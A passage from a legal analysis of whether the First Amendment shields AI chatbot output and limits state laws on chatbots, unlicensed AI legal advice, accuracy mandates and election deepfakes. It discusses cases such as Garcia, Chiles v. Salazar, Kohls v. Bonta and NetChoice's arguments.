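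The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request and argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool. The comparison to a tool fits the tenant's case well in one respect, because a draft the tenant signs and files becomes the tenant's own statement to a court. It fits less well when a chatbot starts a line of conversation the user did not ask for.

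No appeals court ruled on the question. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the parties had agreed to settle and that the court had dismissed the case. Other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's order, but it doesn't bind other judges.

### Defective products

Garcia's suit also treated the chatbot as a defective product, which is the other common way to avoid a First Amendment defense. On this view, a company should not be able to defend a dangerous chatbot as expression, just as a manufacturer cannot defend faulty brakes that way. SF 4997 takes a similar approach by imposing strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, in some cases involving minors and self-harm.

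Barthold replies that books and films are products too. He argues that the state may regulate a chatbot's data practices or cybersecurity, but that a rule about what the chatbot tells people regulates speech. He has a point when the alleged defect is the message, but some defects, such as a missing age check or the lack of a way to report abuse, have little to do with any message. Conway made roughly this distinction when she allowed product claims based on defects in the app rather than on ideas or expressions within it.

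If courts decide that the First Amendment protects chatbot speech, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence, according to a commentary from AEI, a think tank. A family could then lose even after proving the company was careless.

Barthold is open to some safety rules, such as a law against chatbots that try to persuade a minor to commit suicide, and he thinks a duty to refer people in crisis to a hotline could survive strict scrutiny. He objects to laws that make the chatbot stop responding, because they cut off someone who has chosen to seek help there. SF 4997 goes further and requires a 72-hour lockout from companion chatbots. Bos criticized the lockout as clinically rigid and the monitoring it needs as a threat to privacy, but she did not make the free-speech objection. This is surprising, since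 the lockout would block conversation on every subject because of something the user said.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the case to guide both plaintiffs and lawmakers. In another suit, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. These cases concern liability for particular harms. As of early December 2026, no ruling could be found on whether a statute aimed at chatbots violates the First Amendment.

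### Advice that requires a license

Minnesota's best defense of SF 4997 is that it already forbids unlicensed people to practice law or medicine. A tenant, for example, cannot easily tell good legal advice from bad, and could lose their home by following a wrong answer. If the state may stop an unlicensed person from giving that advice, it seems odd that it should have to let a chatbot give it.

The Supreme Court has made this defense harder. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, though it said states may regulate professional conduct even when that incidentally involves speech. On March 31, 2026, about three weeks before Bos's testimony, it decided *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor, had challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, treatment meant to change a client's sexual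 orientation or gender identity. The Court held 8 to 1 that the lower courts should have applied strict scrutiny to the ban as it affected her talk therapy, SCOTUSblog reported.

Colorado had argued that its law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally. The Court rejected that argument, as Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains. The decision, which Bos did not cite, supports her third premise because the chatbot's reply to the tenant consists entirely of words.

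*Chiles* may not fully support Bos's argument, however. Colorado let counselors affirm a client's identity but not try to change it, and *The First Amendment in Therapy* describes the Court treating this as viewpoint discrimination. SF 4997, by contrast, would forbid legal advice whether the chatbot urged the tenant to fight or to move out. Justices Kagan and Sotomayor joined the majority but wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might pose a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). The case was also about what a licensed professional may say to a client, and it did not decide who may give professional advice without a license.

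Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, warned in a passage quoted by CAFE that the reasoning in *Chiles* might make treatments involving a practitioner's speech "effectively unregulatable", even through licensing standards or malpractice suits. If lower courts read *Chiles* that broadly, Bos's argument would be much stronger, but it would also threaten the licensing of human therapists.

A decision from New York is closer to the tenant's situation. Upsolve, a legal technology group, wanted trained non-lawyers to give free legal advice to people facing debt-collection suits. Bloomberg Government's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the group's First Amendment case in March 2026. He found that the state has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation, and that its licensing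 rules are narrowly tailored. Those debtors wanted to receive the advice, as the tenant does. But Kaplan ruled less than four weeks before *Chiles*, so another court might now apply a stricter test.

The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes one such dispute, in which the insurer Nippon Life says ChatGPT encouraged a woman to challenge a settlement she had made with the company and helped her file 21 motions. Nippon wants OpenAI to repay its legal costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). If judges accept that existing licensing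 laws do not cover a machine, states will have more reason to pass bills like SF 4997.

Bos's remaining point is about disclaimers. A notice that the chatbot is not a lawyer would help a tenant who thought it was, but it would not correct a wrong filing deadline. Minnesota could therefore argue that a disclaimer protects people less well than a ban. But the bill also bans correct answers, and a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may have no other source of advice.

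Barthold makes the same complaint about New York's S7263, which also targets "substantive" responses, and suggests narrower rules. A state could forbid chatbots from claiming a license they do not have or telling users that they needn't see a doctor. It could perhaps also require a notice explaining what a hired lawyer would owe the client. Minnesota would probably struggle to show why rules like these are not enough, as strict scrutiny would require, but it would have a reasonable chance of winning under the test Kaplan used.

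### Accuracy and fairness as state standards

Editorial discretion matters more when a state tries to set a standard for a model's views. Connecticut's SB 5, as it stood in March 2026, would forbid companies to offer minors an AI companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" certain behavior, such as putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of "factual accuracy or the user's safety". In testimony published by NetChoice (2026), Patrick Hedger argued that the state would have to decide what is accurate in conversations about religion, values or disputed evidence, which he called compelled speech.

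The objection is persuasive for a conversation about religion, but less so for a companion chatbot that tells a 13-year-old with an eating disorder that skipping meals is a good idea. "Compelled speech" is also imprecise, because the bill does not prescribe any statement. It restricts a product because of what it might output, so Hedger's other claim, that the rule is content-based, is more accurate. His vagueness argument is stronger, because almost any advanced chatbot is "capable of" flattering someone, and a company could not know whether it had complied.

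Hedger also warned Connecticut that NetChoice had won permanent injunctions against age-verification laws in three states. One was Ohio, where the Sixth Circuit ruled for the state in June.

NetChoice has since made the accuracy argument to an administration whose AI policy it supports. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Hedger replied in comments published by NetChoice (2026) that accuracy is not a coherent standard to enforce across all AI output. He cited *Moody* to defend developers' editorial choices and added that users have a right to receive information without government interference.

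But he did accept a narrower rule, writing that the FTC could act where a system purports to state facts and a consumer would reasonably rely on them. He contrasted asking which atoms form a water molecule with asking how the universe began. By that reasoning, Connecticut could write an accuracy rule for some factual claims, so the Connecticut testimony is better read as an objection to the bill's breadth.

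Hedger made a broader claim in the dispute over Colorado's SB 24-205, which required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI, a NetChoice member, sued in April 2026. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force the company to change its training data and prompts to suit the state's views. Hedger praised the suit in a press release in which NetChoice also said that "every stage of AI development involves subjective, protected editorial judgments".

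That argument is too broad. A model that ranks job applicants may involve many subjective choices, but an employer who uses it to reject people because of their race is discriminating, and civil rights law has long covered this. Even Barthold accepts that a state could ban using a language model for discriminatory hiring. The free-speech claim is more plausible where the law would change how a general chatbot talks about race or fairness.

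No court has decided the point in xAI's case. The Justice Department filed its own complaint against the Colorado law on April 24. Three days later, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state to postpone both enforcement and xAI's request for an injunction.

Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. The new law drops the "high-risk" framework and requires documentation and notice to consumers when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). EPIC says the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Under the April agreement,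 xAI can still seek an injunction in the 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law.

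## Laws on deepfakes and election content

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video that shows a real person saying or doing something that never happened. Bos has commented on the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to share intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, and the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill about unauthorized digital replicas of real people. NetChoice's arguments against state laws on election deepfakes come from texts signed by Carl Szabo and its outside lawyers, not by Bos.

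A person who makes and posts a political video is almost certainly speaking, whereas with chatbots it was unclear whether anyone was. The dispute is whether a state may restrict the video because it is false and might change how people vote.

### What AB 2655 required

On September 17, 2024, Governor Newsom signed two California laws on "materially deceptive" election media, meaning media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. AB 2839 let people sue those who distribute it. AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California and gave them four duties:

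- **Removal.** A platform had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove deceptive posts that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election result.
- **Labels.** It had to mark certain other election posts and political advertisements as manipulated and "not authentic", with a link to an explanation.
- **Replies.** It had to let Californians report posts, and tell them within 36 hours what it had or had not done.
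- **Deadline.** It had 72 hours to act on a reported post.

Suppose that three weeks before an election, someone posts a video in which a clone of a candidate's voice promises to close the county hospital. If a user reported the video and the platform did nothing for 72 hours, the candidate could sue but would need "clear and convincing evidence" to win. The law exempted satire and parody.

Szabo had joined four other business groups in asking Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter, CCIA's *AB 2655 "Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024" (Veto Request)* (2024), compares the deadline with California's rule for child sexual abuse material. Under that rule, a platform must confirm a report within 36 hours but has 30 days to reach a final decision, even though software can recognize known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. The hospital video has no such fingerprint and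 is harder to judge. The comparison is good, but a decision after 30 days would come too late for an election three weeks away.

### NetChoice's brief in *Kohls v. Bonta*

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in July 2024 that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He sued over AB 2839 on the day Newsom signed it. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, joined the litigation, as did X Corp. and the video platform Rumble, which challenged AB 2655. In March 2025 NetChoice, whose members include X, submitted a proposed brief supporting the plaintiffs against AB 2655 (NetChoice, 2025).

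NetChoice called the removal duty content-based because it covers only posts about candidates, officials and elections. It added that the duty discriminates by viewpoint. Platforms would have to remove the hospital video because it hurts the candidate, but could leave up a fake video of the same candidate pulling a child from a river. NetChoice argued that the duty must therefore pass strict scrutiny and could not, because users can answer a false video, platforms already moderate manipulated media, and existing law covers defamation.

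The argument for strict scrutiny is hard to rebut, and California accepted that test for AB 2839. The point about voluntary moderation is weaker because it depends on what each company chooses to do. FindLaw notes that X has dropped many of its rules under Elon Musk. NetChoice also said that moderating political media is difficult and prone to error, which is somewhat at odds with its claim that platforms already address much of the problem. But a platform that misjudges a post under its own rules does not face a lawsuit under AB 2655 for the mistake.

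NetChoice argued that the labels were compelled speech. The platform would have to state, in California's words, that the hospital video is not authentic, and imply that it is not satire. Some platforms already label such videos, but in their own words and under their own policies. NetChoice also said that labels spoil satire, which "often works precisely because viewers initially mistake it for genuine content". That is true of some satire, but it also supports California's case, since a viewer who scrolls on after five seconds may never realize the video is satire.

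The brief makes a similar objection to the 36-hour reply rule, under which a platform would have to explain its decision on every report. On this point, NetChoice could cite its earlier victory over the risk reports required by California's design code.

NetChoice argued that AB 2655 was so vague that platforms would remove lawful political speech to be safe. A platform would have to predict whether a post was likely to harm someone's "electoral prospects" and whether a court would consider it satire. It could be sued for wrongly leaving the post up, but the law set no comparable penalty for wrongly taking it down. Bos makes the same argument about the NO FAKES Act.

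NetChoice's last argument relied on Section 230, which bars treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of its users' posts and overrides inconsistent state laws. A candidate who sues a platform for leaving up the hospital video is suing over a decision to publish a user's post. NetChoice said Section 230 also rules out requiring the labels, because courts have treated a failure to warn about a post as another way of blaming the platform for it.

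### Why the First Amendment protects false political speech

Xavier Alvarez lied about having received the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime and held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. States can still punish defamation and fraud, but those claims typically require proof that the lie harmed someone or benefited the liar.

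One reason for protecting lies is that somebody has to decide what counts as a lie. An official with the power to punish political falsehoods could use that power against critics, and people who believe they are telling the truth might keep quiet rather than risk having to prove it.

*Alvarez* leaves states some room to regulate deepfakes, however. The justices who struck down the law did not agree on a single opinion, and the defendant had lied about himself rather than falsely attributed words to someone else. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that it would be another step to hold that lies get as much protection as true speech, and that some courts might treat deepfakes differently.

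### The rulings on the two California laws

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in a preliminary order on October 2, 2024, calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). Final rulings on both laws followed in August 2025, on different grounds.

The court struck down AB 2655 under Section 230. Mendez announced the decision from the bench on August 5 and said that no part of the law could "be salvaged", according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. It expressly leaves their other claims undecided, so the court did not rule on NetChoice's free-speech arguments against AB 2655. NetChoice had asked for an order protecting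 every regulated website, but the judgment names only the two companies. Its reasoning would still apply to any similar service.

Section 230 is also a less secure basis than the First Amendment, since Congress can amend it. It does not protect the person who makes a deepfake, either.

Mendez decided the AB 2839 case on free-speech grounds in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He rejected the comparison with defamation because AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and allowed anyone who received a deceptive video to sue, not just the candidate in it. He then applied strict scrutiny.

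Mendez disagreed with one part of NetChoice's position on AB 2655, that the government has no legitimate interest in making platforms remove political speech. He found that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But the law failed because California had not shown that narrower measures would not work. The state could have targeted false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue.

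AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, which would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the law vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please that candidate's supporters and put off everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it will harm the candidate's chances. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

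California cited *Moody* and argued that the law's valid applications might outweigh the invalid ones. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. The plaintiffs therefore won a facial challenge without cataloguing the law's applications, as NetChoice had failed to do in its design-code case. But the injunction protects only Kohls, the Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert.

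### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Judges in two other states have since reached similar conclusions. On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park held Hawaii's Act 191 unconstitutional in another case brought by the Babylon Bee. The act penalized people who recklessly distributed deceptive election media without a disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes Park's finding that the law punished a mere "risk" of harm to a candidate, which is too speculative to count as defamation or fraud.

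In September, Judge Susan Watters found that a Montana law probably violates the First Amendment. The law requires disclaimers on AI-generated advertisements meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive voters in the 60 days before an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order covers only former legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order cleared the advertisements they planned for the general election.

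Minnesota's law is harsher than any of these. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake close to an election without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office. The law has survived so far because the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the Eighth Circuit's ruling of February 9. The court found that Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, so a reasonable viewer would not be fooled and the law does not cover them. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had voted for the law and had shared the Harris video without a label, could sue, but the court refused her an injunction because she had waited 16 months before suing.

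The Eighth Circuit later declined to rehear the case. The case's next steps may depend on X's separate suit against the same law, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. In December 2025 a judge threw out X's Section 230 claim, the argument that had succeeded in California, without addressing its First Amendment claim, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. FindLaw explains that X had not shown the law was likely to injure it, and that the First Amendment claim is on hold.

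### The states' best case

States can argue that a correction may come too late. If the hospital video appears the night before the vote, many people will see it but few of them will see the candidate's denial before they vote. NetChoice's brief quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's defense of answering bad speech with more speech, but his sentence begins "If there be time to expose through discussion the falsehood and fallacies", and a state could say there isn't enough time on the eve of an election.

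California's and Hawaii's experts testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii answered that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowdsourced fact-checking reduces the spread of false posts. Park acknowledged the conflicting evidence but still found counter-speech a viable alternative. One of Minnesota's experts on this point, Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded his whole declaration.

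The states' argument about timing would support a ban limited to the last few days before an election much better than it supports the laws they passed. AB 2839 applied from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024). Hawaii's act applied from February until the general election in November, but a candidate has plenty of time to deny a video posted in March.

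States can also argue that their laws require disclosure rather than ban speech. Hawaii allowed any deepfake with a disclaimer, which corrects the false impression without keeping the video from voters. But the disclaimer had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text. A smaller label might fare better, though Mendez held that California's label requirement would fail even without its size rule, because it singled out satire and left other deceptive videos unlabeled. By January 2026, the Vermont legislature had a copy of Mendez's order in its file on S.23, a bill about synthetic media in elections.

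NetChoice has supported disclosure when the duty falls on someone else. In the veto letter, it recommended AB 2355, which makes political committees disclose AI-generated content, as the "key mechanism" for dealing with deceptive election material. AB 2355 also compels speech and resembles the Montana law that Watters blocked, although the Montana law targets harmful or deceptive advertisements. NetChoice has good practical reasons to prefer placing the duty on committees, since a committee knows how it made its own advertisement and a platform does not, but its compelled-speech argument seems to apply to both.

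Szabo's main response to the states is that their existing laws are enough. In *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024), he told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that fraud, defamation and election statutes cover most malicious deepfakes. His leading example was the fake Biden robocall, but he misdated it to 2023 and said the voice announced Biden's withdrawal from the race. He then cited a New Hampshire law against falsely reporting that a candidate has withdrawn. Mendez's order describes calls that told people not to vote, which that law would not cover. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression in 2025.

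Szabo was more persuasive about careless definitions. An Iowa bill would have required a disclaimer on political material made with AI, but it defined AI so broadly that automatic cropping or color correction might count. A genuine photograph could then carry a disclaimer that makes it look fake.

### Where Bos draws the line

Two days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, Bos commented on a Senate hearing about deepfakes. In the NetChoice release *Senate Subcommittee Should Get Deepfake Policy Right With Real, Clear Fixes*, she said nonconsensual deepfakes "can damage a person’s life and dignity" and raised no objection to the new law. She said any further legislation should address "real, tangible harms" while respecting free speech. The unsigned part of the release supports the Stop Deepfake CSAM Act, which would make clear that using AI to modify intimate images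 of children is illegal. Szabo had endorsed the same proposal in 2024, along with a bill against sharing sexual deepfakes of adults to coerce, harass or intimidate them.

It is reasonable under *Alvarez* to draw the line between fake nudes and election deepfakes. A fake nude injures a particular person even if everyone knows it is fake, and counter-speech cannot repair that injury. The harm from an election deepfake depends on whether voters believe it and change their votes, which is much harder to prove.

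The distinction is less clear for platforms. The Take It Down Act also requires them to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, a shorter deadline than the one NetChoice objected to in California. Bos mentioned only the act's criminal provisions. To meet the deadline, platforms may remove lawful images under this act too, since they cannot tell from an image whether the person consented. Bos could answer that the public loses less when a platform wrongly removes an intimate image than when it wrongly removes political criticism.

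xAI has tested the limits of laws on intimate images. It sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI "nudification", which the legislature had passed with one vote against. MPR News (2026) broadcast the view that Minnesota probably has a stronger case than California did, because California's law reached political speech. The court has twice refused to block the ban. In the later ruling, the judge said that xAI's delay in suing suggested it did not fear irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

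Bos objects more strongly to the NO FAKES Act. NetChoice's 2025 release called the bill overbroad and a violation of the First Amendment. In a later statement, issued on the day the Senate Judiciary Committee was scheduled to amend and vote on the bill, NetChoice said it shared the bill's goal but asked for changes. Bos said the bill creates a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. NetChoice says a platform that fails to meet its takedown duties could owe up to $750,000 per work, compared with $25,000 if it complied in good faith.

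Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a comedian's AI impression of a singer, and its lawyers think there is a 5 percent chance that the video is unlawful. With the maximum penalty of $750,000, leaving the video up has an expected cost of $37,500. Taking it down costs the platform only what the video would have earned, which for most videos is far less. So the platform removes a video that is 95 percent likely to be lawful, and it would do the same with thousands of others.

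The calculation assumes that the platform would owe the maximum. If it owed only $25,000 because it had reviewed the complaint honestly and got it wrong, the expected cost would fall to $1,250, which is still more than most videos earn. The comedian could file a counter-notice to get the video restored, but Bos calls that procedure "unworkable".
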